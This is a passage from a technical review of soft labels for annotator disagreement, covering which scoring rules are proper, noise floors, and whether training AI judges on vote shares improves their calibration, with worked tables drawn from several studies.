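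The first two rows are the most useful for a developer on a small budget. A model trained on shares from three votes per pair did better on both measures than one trained on the majority label from a hundred votes. A project with only three votes per pair might gain a little less, because Kohli always used all hundred votes on the separate set of pairs used to decide when to stop training.

With ten votes, adding an imaginary third of a vote for each of the three labels reduced the divergence to 0.137, almost the same as with a hundred votes. The added votes made no clear difference to the entropy correlation. They correct zeros in the same way for every pair, so they can't help identify which pairs are contested.

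Smoothing the majority labels by a fixed amount requires no extra votes. Kohli tried five amounts, and the entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, about the same as for hard labels, while soft labels reached 0.64. The heaviest smoothing matched the vote shares better than soft labels did on the most contested third of the pairs, with a divergence of 0.143 against 0.167, but much worse on the clearest third, with 0.265 against 0.121.

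Kohli found a similar pattern on DICES-990, a set of chatbot conversations that at least 58 people each rated as safe or unsafe. Three votes produced 90% of the improvement in divergence seen with 58 votes, and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. These percentages are rough because the 58-vote result came from a single training run. The entropy figure rose from 93% at 50 votes to 100% at 58, and eight more votes are unlikely to have made that much difference.

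Khurana and colleagues had been less optimistic, concluding that three to five votes were too few to teach a model what the crowd thinks. They trained another language model, RoBERTa-large, on 41,832 posts with one to five votes each. The model was slightly better calibrated with soft labels than with hard labels, but it was still mostly confident about posts on which annotators disagreed.

Khurana and colleagues' result may be partly due to their use of the softmax, which sets a target of 0.95 for a post with a vote of four to one. A model that matches this target will be confident about a contested post. In Kohli's experiment, plain vote shares from three votes achieved half the possible improvement in finding contested items. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them can't show how much of Khurana and colleagues' result came from the formula and how much from the number of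 votes.

To make up for the missing votes, Khurana and colleagues found annotators who had each labelled more than 2,000 posts and trained a separate small model to predict each person's answers. They combined these predictions to estimate the crowd's split, and their system abstained when the main classifier's prediction was too far from that estimate. On hate speech, this worked about as well as existing methods for deciding when to abstain. On sentence pairs, where they could train on ChaosNLI's hundred votes per pair, it worked better.

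### When an annotator would accept two answers

Collecting more votes cannot recover information that the form prevented annotators from giving. Most forms make an annotator pick one label, even if she thinks a comment is toxic under one reading of the guidelines and acceptable under another. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this ambiguity rating indeterminacy. They distinguish a forced choice, where the rater picks one option, from a response set, where she marks every option she considers reasonable.

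The two can give very different impressions of a judge. Suppose that people and two AI judges rate the same comment, with the judges' shares taken over repeated answers:

| Rater | Accepts only "toxic" | Accepts only "not toxic" | Accepts both | How it chooses when both fit | Forced-choice share for "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Half pick each | 0.55 |
| First judge | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Always "not toxic" | 0.40 |
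| Second judge | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | Never arises | 0.55 |

The first judge accepts the same ratings as people, but its forced-choice answers don't match theirs. The second judge matches the forced-choice share exactly but never treats both ratings as acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal the response sets unless the instructions say what to do when several ratings fit. One solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

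Response sets give the share of people who accept each option. In the example, 70% accept "toxic" and 60% accept "not toxic". These shares add up to 130% rather than 100%, so they aren't a soft label, and a developer has to compare each one separately with the judge's figure for that option. The advantage is that whoever uses the judge can decide how to treat responses that accept both labels. A moderation team might remove every comment that a reasonable person could call toxic, while a team studying free expression might count only clear cases as toxic.

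Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. A judge chosen by its agreement with forced-choice ratings could perform up to 31% worse than one chosen by response sets. On a toxicity task in an earlier version of the study, which used eight models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first by forced choice and Mistral Small ranked second to last. By response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% less consistent with people's decisions.

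These percentages use response sets as the standard, so they matter only to developers who want to know what people would accept. A developer who needs to predict how people will vote on a form with two options should still use forced choices. Forced-choice shares also remain a reasonable target when few people find more than one answer acceptable, but the votes alone don't show how many people do. ChaosNLI can't be used to find out, because its hundred annotators each chose one label, whereas Weber-Genzel and colleagues let their four annotators choose several.

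### Whose disagreement the label records

Collecting more votes from one group does not make a soft label describe another group's judgements. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied this with MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot replies, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. The experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons.

To avoid breaking ties, Jha focused on 2,885 items where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The crowd workers and experts gave different labels to 23.6% of these items and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In a smaller dataset, MT-Bench, Jha compared labels from the benchmark's authors with labels from recruited experts on 246 items. These two groups gave different labels to 30.5% of the items and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

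Those percentages don't show how far the groups' preferences differ, because a pair of annotators is too small a sample. Suppose crowd workers and experts have the same 70 to 30 split on an item. If two random crowd workers agree with each other and two random experts do too, the pairs will still pick opposite winners 26% of the time. With a 90 to 10 split, this happens 2% of the time. A mixture of such items could produce a rate of 9.2% with no difference between the groups. Jha calls 9.2% a minimum because the items with agreement are easier than average, but treating every split pair as a tie lowers the rate to 2.5%. A fair test would compare experts with crowd workers and with other experts.

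Jha's results for AI judges are better evidence that the groups differ. On items where a judge gave the same verdict after Jha swapped the order of the replies, three open-weight judges all agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. In Jha's planned main analysis, which covered all the items, the gaps were 2.2 to 4.3 points, and two of the three were no longer clearly different from zero. If the gap is real, a judge's reported rate of agreement with people depends partly on which people the developer hired.

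The choice of group did not change the ranking of the six chatbots in either dataset, because most of the differences between items cancelled out in the averages. Jha estimates that changing the group would alter a ranking of six chatbots 28% of the time and a ranking of ten 86% of the time, since the gaps between chatbots are smaller when there are more of them. The differences do not cancel out when a developer uses soft labels one item at a time.

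Screening also changes the group, because the soft label describes only the people who pass. A stricter test removes more careless people, but it also removes some who see the items differently. Collins and colleagues wanted to keep a range of perceptions, so they did not exclude anyone just for disagreeing with the official CIFAR-10 labels. Their annotators' first choice matched the official label about 84% of the time, compared with 95% in CIFAR-10H, although their images were also harder.

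Developers can leave these choices open by publishing each annotator's votes and the group the annotator belongs to. Jha also tried to use two other preference datasets but could not, because PRISM had only one participant per conversation and HelpSteer2 was released with its annotators' scores already combined, so others cannot work out how any group of them would have split.

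## How predictions are scored against a soft label

Developers usually have only a sample of the annotator pool's votes to score predictions against. The score should still be best, on average, for a system that predicts the true share of the whole pool that would choose each label. Some common measures meet this condition with a single vote per item, while others need many.

### The Brier score with one vote and with many

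With several labels, the Brier score adds up the squared errors on all of them. Let $q_k$ be the predicted probability of label $k$ and $p_k$ its true share in the pool. Let $y_k$ be 1 if a randomly chosen annotator picks label $k$ and 0 otherwise. The error on one label then has two parts:

$$q_k - y_k = (q_k - p_k) + (p_k - y_k)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over annotators removes the cross term, because $y_k$ equals $p_k$ on average. The second bracket leaves the variance of a single vote, $p_k(1-p_k)$. Since the shares add up to 1, the total over all labels is

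$$E\sum_k (q_k-y_k)^2 = \sum_k (q_k-p_k)^2 + \Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

The system's prediction affects only one part of the score, the squared distance between the prediction and the true shares. The rest is a constant that depends on how divided the pool is.

For a pool split 70 to 30, the constant is 0.42. This is twice the 0.21 given earlier for the same split, because the sum counts both the error on A and the equal error on B. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) notes that a Brier score can be a mean over the labels instead of a sum, so a published score is hard to interpret unless you know which form the researchers used.

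If the developer averages $m$ votes into a soft label before scoring, the constant is divided by $m$. It then equals the soft label's own sampling error, and it is the lowest expected penalty that any system can get:

| True split of the pool | 1 vote | 5 votes | 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90–10 | 0.18 | 0.036 | 0.0018 |
| 70–30 | 0.42 | 0.084 | 0.0042 |
| 50–50 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.0050 |

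A developer has to average the votes before scoring the prediction. If the developer instead scores the prediction against each of the $m$ votes and then averages the penalties, the result still includes a constant of 0.42 on a 70–30 item.

The constant is the same for every system tested on the same items, so it does not affect which one is expected to score best, but it makes improvements look smaller. Suppose people would split 70 to 30 on every item, each item has one vote, and two systems have penalties of 0.46 and 0.44. The second system's penalty is only about 4% lower, but its squared distance from the true split is half as large, 0.02 instead of 0.04. Scores from different datasets aren't comparable unless the developer subtracts each dataset's constant.

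### Estimating the noise floor

The noise floor is the error that even a perfect predictor would show because the target rests on a finite number of votes. For the Brier score, a developer can estimate an item's floor from its observed vote shares $\hat{p}_k$:

$$\frac{1-\sum_k \hat{p}_k^2}{m-1}$$

Dividing by $m-1$ instead of $m$ corrects for the fact that small samples tend to look less divided than the pool. With seven votes for A and three for B, the estimate is 0.42/9, or 0.047. A system that gives A a probability of 0.9 has a squared distance of 0.08 from these votes, and subtracting the estimate leaves 0.033. A system that gives A exactly 0.7 gets −0.047. A squared distance can't be negative, so subtracting the estimate is useful only when the results are averaged over many items. The estimate also requires at least two votes per item.

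Most other measures have no formula this simple, but a developer can estimate the floor by comparing people with people:

1. Divide each item's votes at random into two equal halves.
2. Calculate the measure between the halves, as if one were a prediction, and average over the items.
3. Repeat with new random divisions and average the results.
4. Scale the average down, because both halves contain sampling error, whereas a perfect prediction contains none.

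For squared distance, the floor against the full set of votes is a quarter of the average from step 3. For Manhattan distance, it is about half of that average, provided each half of the votes is large enough for its errors to be roughly normal.

The judge's error of 0.458 on ChaosNLI is about four times that of a perfect predictor scored against 50 votes. Lail describes it as triple the "noise ceiling" of 0.158, but that is the distance between two halves of 50 votes each. A perfect predictor would differ from 50 votes by only about 0.158/√2, or 0.11.

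### Whether total variation distance is a proper score

Baan and colleagues describe total variation distance (their DistCE, half the Manhattan distance) as a proper scoring rule. A single 70–30 item is enough to test this. If a system gives A a probability of $q$ and the developer compares this with one random vote, the distance is $1-q$ when the vote is A and $q$ when it is B. The expected distance is

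$$0.7(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$$

This falls steadily as $q$ rises, so the best report is 1.

| Report for A | Expected distance | Expected Brier penalty (one label) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Total variation distance is not a proper score when the target is a single sampled label. On average, a system that reports the true shares gets a worse distance than one that puts all the probability on the most popular label. That report gets the best average distance even with more than two labels.

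*Properization* (2018) describes a general way to repair such rules by scoring each forecaster as if they had made the report with the best expected score under their beliefs. For absolute error on a yes-or-no question, the repaired rule is the misclassification error, which is proper but not strictly proper. Reporting 0.7 then gets the same score as reporting 0.99, so the repaired rule no longer rewards overconfidence but doesn't penalise it.

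Averaging several votes before scoring reduces the problem. With two labels, the best prediction is then the median of the vote shares the pool could produce.

| Votes per item | Best report if the true share is 0.7 | Best report if the true share is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The best report is always within $1/m$ of the true share. With a hundred votes per item, as in ChaosNLI, the distortion is therefore at most one percentage point, so Baan and colleagues' results on that dataset are safe. The distance is also safe when the developer knows the full distribution, as with Lail's weighted dice, because then only the true shares give a distance of zero. With five or fewer votes per item, the Brier score is the better choice.

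Soft accuracy adds up the smaller of the predicted and observed shares for each label, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) adapted it from the study of satellite images and recommends it as easy to interpret, because a soft accuracy of 0.8 means that the system predicted 80% of the judgement distribution correctly. That interpretation holds for the observed votes, but when there are only a few of them, a system can raise its expected soft accuracy by exaggerating the majority's share.

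### What the best report means

Even under a proper score, the best report depends on what the developer uses as the target.

Suppose one system knows that the pool splits 70 to 30 in favour of A. Another is unsure about the pool, and thinks it equally likely that 90% would say A or that only 40% would. Their best reports for A under the Brier or logarithmic score are as follows:

| Target | Pool known to split 70–30 | Pool uncertain |
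|---|---|---|
| One random annotator's label | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Majority of three votes | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Majority of a hundred votes | almost 1 | 0.51 |

The top row shows the expected share of people who choose A. The other rows show the probability that A wins the vote, which also depends on the number of voters. Voted labels don't always call for more confidence. The system that is unsure about the pool should report less confidence when the target is a large vote, because it can't predict well which side would win.

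Near-certainty about the 70–30 cluster in Tao and colleagues' artificial dataset was therefore correct for the majority-vote labels used to fit the temperature. It was wrong only when they scored it against randomly chosen annotators. A developer should use individual votes or their average as the target to predict the share of people who choose each label, and the majority decision to predict that decision.

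### Logarithms, entropy and bins

Averaged over the pool, the logarithmic penalty is called cross-entropy. It exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence by the entropy of the pool:

$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} - \sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) gives the general version, in which the expected penalty under any proper score is a divergence from the truth plus a generalised entropy. For the Brier score, the divergence is the squared distance and the entropy is the constant $1-\sum_k p_k^2$.

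Cross-entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence rank systems identically on the same items, because they differ by an amount that doesn't depend on the prediction. Only the divergence is zero for a perfect prediction of known shares. With few votes, though, even a perfect prediction has an average divergence above zero, because the developer subtracts the entropy of the observed votes, which is on average lower than the pool's. With three votes from a 70–30 pool, that average is 0.21. More votes per item bring it closer to zero, but the expected cross-entropy of a perfect prediction stays at 0.61.

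Both become infinite if even one annotator in a hundred chose a label to which the system gives zero probability. A developer can set a minimum probability, but the average score may then depend heavily on that minimum.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values. It compares the prediction and the votes with the midpoint between them and averages the two Kullback–Leibler divergences:

$$JSD(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL\Big(p\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{p+q}{2}\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL\Big(q\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{p+q}{2}\Big)$$

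With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common. It is not a proper score when the target is a single sampled label, because a prediction other than the true share can have a lower expected divergence. On an item where annotators split 70–30, predicting the true share of 0.70 gives an expected divergence of 0.266, while predicting 0.82 gives 0.258.

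Entropy measures compare only how much doubt the prediction and the soft label express. When an item has only one vote, the observed entropy is always zero, so only a completely certain prediction can bring Baan and colleagues' entropy difference to zero. A system that favours the wrong label every time can still have a perfect score on the entropy correlation that Kohli and Kurniawan and colleagues used.

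| Measure | Best report with one vote, if the true share is 0.7 | Score of a perfect prediction of known shares |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score against the shares | 0.70 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.70 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.82 | 0 |
| Total variation distance | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute entropy difference | 0 or 1 | 0 |

ECE with sampled labels has a different problem, which comes from sorting predictions into bins. Even if a system is perfectly calibrated, chance will make the accuracy in a bin a little higher or lower than its confidence. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance differences can't cancel out. In a bin with $n$ answers and a true accuracy of $a$, the expected gap is about

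$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If a system gives a hundred answers at 70% confidence and each has a 70% chance of being correct, its accuracy will still differ from 70% by an average of about 3.7 percentage points by chance. Using fewer, wider bins reduces this sampling error, but overconfident and underconfident predictions are then more likely to land in the same bin and cancel out, which makes the expected calibration error (ECE) too low.

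Tao and colleagues averaged the ECE over a hundred random draws of the labels. This makes the result steadier but doesn't remove the upward bias, because chance creates gaps between confidence and accuracy in every draw, and the ECE counts each gap as positive, so they can't cancel out. Their ChaosNLI test set had about 1,550 items. With three labels, the top probability is always at least a third, so it can fall in only ten of the 15 bins. If the predictions were spread evenly over those ten, a perfectly calibrated system would have an ECE of about 2.7%. The best corrections scored between 2.6% and 3.5%, so the small differences among them may mean little. Their advantage over temperature scaling with voted labels is much too large for this bias to explain.

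A developer can remove most of this bias by averaging the labels before taking the absolute value. They would compare each bin's average confidence with the average share of votes for its predicted labels. The remaining sampling error comes from the votes, without the extra randomness of drawing one label per item.

### A competition on predicting disagreement

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on the third Learning With Disagreements competition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. Teams could predict each item's soft label, the answers of individual annotators, or both. The four datasets were:

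- 7,036 replies in conversations, which four to six people each rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6
- 18,778 exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, which an average of five people each marked as ironic or not
- 500 pairs of questions, which the same four people rated from −5 to 5 for how far they paraphrase each other
- the 500 sentence pairs from Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, with the labels that the four annotators gave in the first round

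Earlier editions used cross-entropy, but the organisers replaced it because previous research had found that it behaves counterintuitively as a measure of distance. They used Manhattan distance for irony and an adapted version for the sentence pairs, where annotators could choose several labels.

For the two rating scales, they used Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total distance that probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everybody rates a reply 5 for sarcasm, a prediction of 4 has a Wasserstein distance of 1, and a prediction of 1 has a distance of 4. Manhattan distance treats these two mistakes as equally bad.

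The table shows the three highest-ranked systems and two simple baselines. Lower is better throughout.

| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Most frequent distribution | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |
| Random | 1.543 | 0.687 | 3.350 | 0.676 |

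All three systems predicted how each annotator would answer and then combined these predictions into a soft label. Opt-ICL and DeMeVa gave a large language model examples of each annotator's past answers, while twinhter trained a smaller model on text-annotator pairs. This suggests that knowing who the annotators are helps to predict the soft label. But every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether the systems could predict the judgements of new annotators.

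The leaderboard doesn't include a noise floor, so the irony scores are difficult to interpret. With five votes, a perfect predictor would have an expected Manhattan distance of 0.35 on a 70–30 item and 0.24 on a 90–10 item. If the average floor were 0.30, Opt-ICL would have closed 44% of the gap between the most-frequent baseline and a perfect predictor, compared with only 19% of the gap between the baseline and zero.

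Leonardelli and colleagues call the new measures intuitive and robust, and mention as a limitation that the maximum score varies between datasets. But when an item has only five votes, both Manhattan and Wasserstein distance can reward overconfidence. With a single vote per item, a system gets its best average Wasserstein score by putting all its probability on the median rating. The risk is greatest on the irony and sarcasm datasets, where different people rated different items. On the other two datasets, the same four people labelled everything. If the aim is to predict those four people's answers, the target has no sampling error and neither distance rewards overconfidence.

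In *PromotionGo at LeWiDi-2025*, Huang, Abeynayake and Cui (2025) describe a system that tied for first place on irony. They trained it to minimise the Manhattan distance directly. In a comparison without their other improvements, this gave a distance of 0.451, which was 0.034 lower than training with cross-entropy. They take this as evidence that the distance is a suitable training objective for soft labels.

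Part of the gain could come from overconfidence, which Huang and colleagues did not check for. On an item with five votes and a true split of 90–10, reporting 1 instead of 0.9 lowers the expected distance from 0.24 to 0.20, about as much as the whole gain. Scoring the same predictions with the Brier score would help show whether they had moved closer to the true shares. Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 training methods on six datasets and found that training on soft labels or individual annotations generally beat training on their new soft measures.

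### Scoring judges where people agree

An average over a whole dataset can make a judge look as reliable as people even when it makes many errors on clear items. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, therefore propose grouping items by how far people agree and scoring the judge separately on each group. For each MNLI item, they compared the most common of 20 answers from Claude 3 Sonnet with the majority of five human votes.

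| Human votes | Share of items | Agreement among people (alpha) | Judge and human majority (alpha) | Judge matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Over all items, the judge appears to agree with the human majority slightly better than people agree with each other. But when all five people gave the same answer, the judge gave a different one 11% of the time, and 20% of the time on SNLI.

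Elangovan and colleagues explain the misleading total with a simulation in which a third labeller answers at random. When two people disagree, the random label matches either one of them or neither, so it can't agree with people less than they agree with each other. A dataset with enough contested items can therefore make even random answers look competitive.

But the gap between the two alpha columns exaggerates the contrast. People's alpha is 1.00 in the second row because Elangovan and colleagues selected items on which people all agreed. In the lower rows, the judge has an advantage because its column compares two majorities, which vary less than individual answers. The 11% and 20% are more informative because they don't depend on a comparison with people's alpha.

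Even these figures probably include some items that are not clear-cut. Five votes from a 70–30 pool are unanimous 17% of the time, and a judge that correctly reports 0.7 on such an item would look underconfident. A developer with more votes can avoid this by using some of them to group the items and the rest to score the judge. Each group then needs its own noise floor, close to zero for the clear items and much higher for the contested ones.

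For ratings and preferences, Elangovan and colleagues add a binned Jensen–Shannon divergence. They group items by their median human rating or most common human preference, pool all the human votes in each group, and compare them with all the AI judge's answers there. This works with as few as three votes per item, which is too few to compare distributions item by item. Plotting the groups can also show where a judge goes wrong. When Mistral Large rated summaries for coherence from 1 to 5, it never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the median human rating was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

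Pooling can hide errors on individual items. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of unanimous items and items whose votes split 60 to 40, all with A in the majority. Overall, 80% of the votes are for A. A judge that gives A a probability of 60% on the unanimous items and 100% on the contested ones also averages 80%, so its binned divergence is zero even though it is off by 40 percentage points on every item.

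The measures can also rank judges differently. On 38 comparisons between replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, GPT-4 as a judge matched the human majority 61% of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet 50%. But Claude had the lower, and so better, binned divergence (0.13 against 0.18). With so few comparisons, neither difference is reliable. Claude also gave 20 answers per comparison while GPT-4 gave only one, which could have made Claude's pooled distribution smoother and closer to the human one.

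## Whether soft labels make AI judges better calibrated

A developer who wants a judge's confidence to match the spread of human judgement can retrain the judge or correct its probabilities without retraining. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a detailed experiment on retraining. (These are not the Li and colleagues who measured the panel of 32 judges.) The judge reads a question with two replies and writes the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer reply B.

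### Two ways to train a judge on votes

They trained two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each training method used 50,000 votes from another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, rather than from people.

The supervised method used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. If seven of the ten votes favour B, the training text contains the number 0.7, and the judge learns to reproduce that text token by token. In one version, the text also includes reasoning that leads to the number. This training penalises a wrong digit regardless of how far off the number is, so when the target is 0.7, writing 0.6 can incur the same penalty as writing 0.1.

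The reinforcement-learning method uses 50,000 prompts with one vote each. The judge generates 32 answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. The reward is either 1 minus the Brier penalty for that vote or the negative of the logarithmic penalty. For the logarithmic reward, Li and colleagues keep the stated probability between 0.001 and 0.999. An answer without a readable number gets the lowest possible reward. Training includes no vote shares, but both rewards are proper scores, so the average reward is highest when the judge reports the vote share.

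The table shows results on 1,000 other prompts, each with ten Gemini votes. "Error" is the mean squared difference between the judge's probability and the vote share, and "agreement" is how often the judge's verdict matches the majority.

| Judge | Gemma error | Gemma ECE | Gemma agreement | Qwen error | Qwen ECE | Qwen agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated confidence | 0.1255 | 0.1183 | 78% | 0.1823 | 0.1846 | 67% |
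| Untrained, stated after reasoning | 0.1065 | 0.0869 | 79% | 0.1571 | 0.1693 | 72% |
| Untrained, share of 30 samples | 0.1217 | 0.1374 | 79% | 0.1840 | 0.2075 | 73% |
| Untrained, token probabilities | 0.1162 | 0.1285 | 81% | 0.1775 | 0.2102 | 74% |
| The same with temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 0.0827 | 81% | 0.1173 | 0.1529 | 74% |
| Supervised | 0.0972 | 0.0972 | 83% | 0.1143 | 0.1341 | 83% |
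| Supervised, with reasoning | 0.1033 | 0.1111 | 82% | 0.1033 | 0.1095 | 81% |
| Reinforcement, Brier reward | 0.0764 | 0.0879 | 87% | 0.0893 | 0.1015 | 86% |
| Reinforcement, logarithmic reward | 0.0934 | 0.1141 | 85% | 0.1192 | 0.1472 | 82% |

Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward gave the lowest squared error on both models. Li and colleagues think the logarithmic reward did worse because its heavy penalties for confident mistakes make training unstable.

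### How much of the gain comes from soft labels

Li and colleagues report that training cut the squared error by 18% to 51% and the ECE by 4% to 45%. Those ranges match comparisons with the untrained judges' plain stated confidence, one of the weakest baselines. The best trained judge's squared error is 9% lower than that of temperature scaling on Gemma and 24% lower on Qwen.

On Gemma, temperature scaling gives a lower squared error than three of the four trained judges and a lower ECE than all four. An untrained judge that reasons before stating its confidence also has a slightly lower ECE than any trained one. The paper's claim that its methods consistently beat the baselines on every measure is therefore wrong for Gemma. If Li and colleagues fitted the temperature to majority labels, fitting it to vote shares would probably improve its results further, as it did for Tao and colleagues.

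The ECE columns are a poor test of the paper's aim, though. Li and colleagues turned each item's ten votes into a majority label, dropped the ties, and computed the ECE against the remaining labels. A judge that reported the exact vote shares would look underconfident on this measure. Squared error is the better measure because it compares the judge's reported probabilities with the vote shares.

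With ten votes per item, sampling noise accounts for at most 0.025 of that squared error. Subtracting it from the best result on Gemma leaves at least 0.051, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 23 percentage points. For an item that split seven to three, the best trained judge would often have output a value near 0.9 or 0.5.

Part of the improvement is in accuracy. For Qwen, agreement with the majority rose from 74% to 86%, which temperature scaling can't achieve because it never changes a verdict. Picking the more popular reply more often lowers a judge's squared error even if its confidence is no better calibrated.

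The main comparison also lacks an important control, the same model trained on majority labels, so the gains could come from training on thousands of Gemini's verdicts in any form. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) includes such a control. It measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between judges' predictions and human judgements on four datasets. Untrained models typically had a divergence above 2.0. Training on a single label per item removed more than half of that, bringing two models to between 0.59 and 0.83. Training on whole distributions lowered the divergence further while keeping accuracy about the same.

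This measure is also very sensitive to small probabilities. When people split 70–30 on an item, a judge that gives the minority label a probability of one in 6,000 has a divergence of 2.0. Raising that probability to 1.3% lowers the divergence to 0.7, although the judge is still badly overconfident.

Li and colleagues' best judge also learned from hard labels, since each of its prompts had a single vote. But because these labels were individual votes rather than the winning labels from several votes, the judge could still learn the vote shares from them, just as Tao and colleagues could fit a temperature to one random vote per item.

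### More prompts or more votes

Li and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed number of votes, reinforcement learning on many prompts with one vote each works better than supervised training on fewer prompts with ten votes each. This comparison changes both the training method and the data. If training with a proper reward teaches probabilities better than training to copy digits, reinforcement learning might have done better even on identical data.

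They ran one experiment that partly separates the effect of the method from the effect of the data. They trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 ten-vote prompts from the supervised method. This judge had better agreement and ECE than the untrained judge but did worse than the judge trained on 50,000 single-vote prompts. So with the same method, using more prompts worked better than using more votes per prompt. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between the two methods comes from the method itself.

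Reinforcement learning saves votes but not computation. The judge trained this way had to write at least 1.6 million answers during training, whereas supervised training made three passes through its much smaller set. A team that pays specialists for each vote may find this worthwhile, but reinforcement learning also needs ten times as many distinct prompts, which may be hard to find in a narrow field.

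### Whether the order of the replies still matters

Judges often favour a reply because of whether it comes first or second. Li and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, counted how often the judge picked the same reply, and compared the probabilities it gave. A judge that gives reply B 0.7 in one order should give reply A 0.3 in the other, so the "deviation" in the table is how far these two probabilities are from adding up to 1.

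| Judge | Gemma, same verdict | Gemma deviation | Qwen, same verdict | Qwen deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated confidence | 73% | 0.22 | 50% | 0.35 |
| Untrained, stated after reasoning | 81% | 0.17 | 64% | 0.31 |
| Temperature scaling | 80% | 0.12 | 65% | 0.20 |
| Supervised | 84% | 0.19 | 83% | 0.18 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 78% | 0.23 | 83% | 0.17 |
| Reinforcement, Brier reward | 89% | 0.10 | 90% | 0.10 |
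| Reinforcement, logarithmic reward | 88% | 0.12 | 87% | 0.13 |

The share of identical verdicts is the more reliable measure, because pulling every probability towards 0.5 automatically shrinks the deviation. Temperature scaling did this on Gemma, where the deviation fell from 0.19 to 0.12 without changing any verdict. Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the bias, especially on Qwen. But one verdict in ten still depends on the order, so the paper goes too far in calling the bias nearly eliminated.

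Soft labels may have little to do with a judge's ability to ignore the order of the replies. Li and colleagues included every training pair twice, with the replies swapped and the label flipped, which teaches a judge to ignore the order whatever kind of label it learns from. A developer can also run an untrained judge in both orders and average the results, which takes twice the computation, but Li and colleagues didn't include this method in their baselines.

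### The tests against human judgement

All the figures so far compare the judges with Gemini's votes. To test the judges against human judgement, Li and colleagues used PandaLM, a set of 1,000 comparisons, each labelled by three people. Gemma trained with the Brier reward agreed with the human majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4, a 2023 model.

This measures accuracy against a label chosen by vote, so it can't show whether the judge's probabilities match how people's votes split. A judge that reported 0.99 for every verdict would get the same result as one that gave the same verdicts at 0.6. Three votes per item are too few to check calibration on a single item, but they are enough to compute an average Brier score and subtract the noise floor, so the researchers could have tested calibration on the same data.

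The judges also did less well on PandaLM's F1 score, which gives ties the same weight as wins for A or B. Five of the eight trained judges scored below GPT-4. Several combined high agreement with low precision and recall, as would be expected if they almost never predicted ties. Rarely predicting ties would be surprising in judges trained to recognise when opinion is divided.

Li and colleagues also predicted how often people would prefer the model Gemma 1.0 to its successor on 900 prompts. People preferred Gemma 1.0 43% of the time. The trained judges came closer to this than the untrained ones, but no method came within six percentage points. Even an accurate average over 900 prompts would not show that the individual predictions were accurate.

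Training a judge to predict disagreement could make it worse at questions with one right answer. On JudgeBench, which covers mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge, the trained Gemma was 47% accurate, compared with 45% for Gemini-1.5-pro and 51% for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that training did no harm, but they don't report JudgeBench scores for Gemma or Qwen before training, so readers can't tell whether accuracy fell.

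### Reading more from an untrained judge

Most judges compute probabilities that developers then discard. Suppose a judge grades two replies on a scale from 1 to 9, and its most probable score for each is 7. Taking the most probable score, or mode, gives a tie. Now suppose the judge gives a score of 8 a probability of 0.4 for the first reply and 0.1 for the second, with the rest on 7. The mean scores are then 7.4 and 7.1, so the first reply ranks higher.

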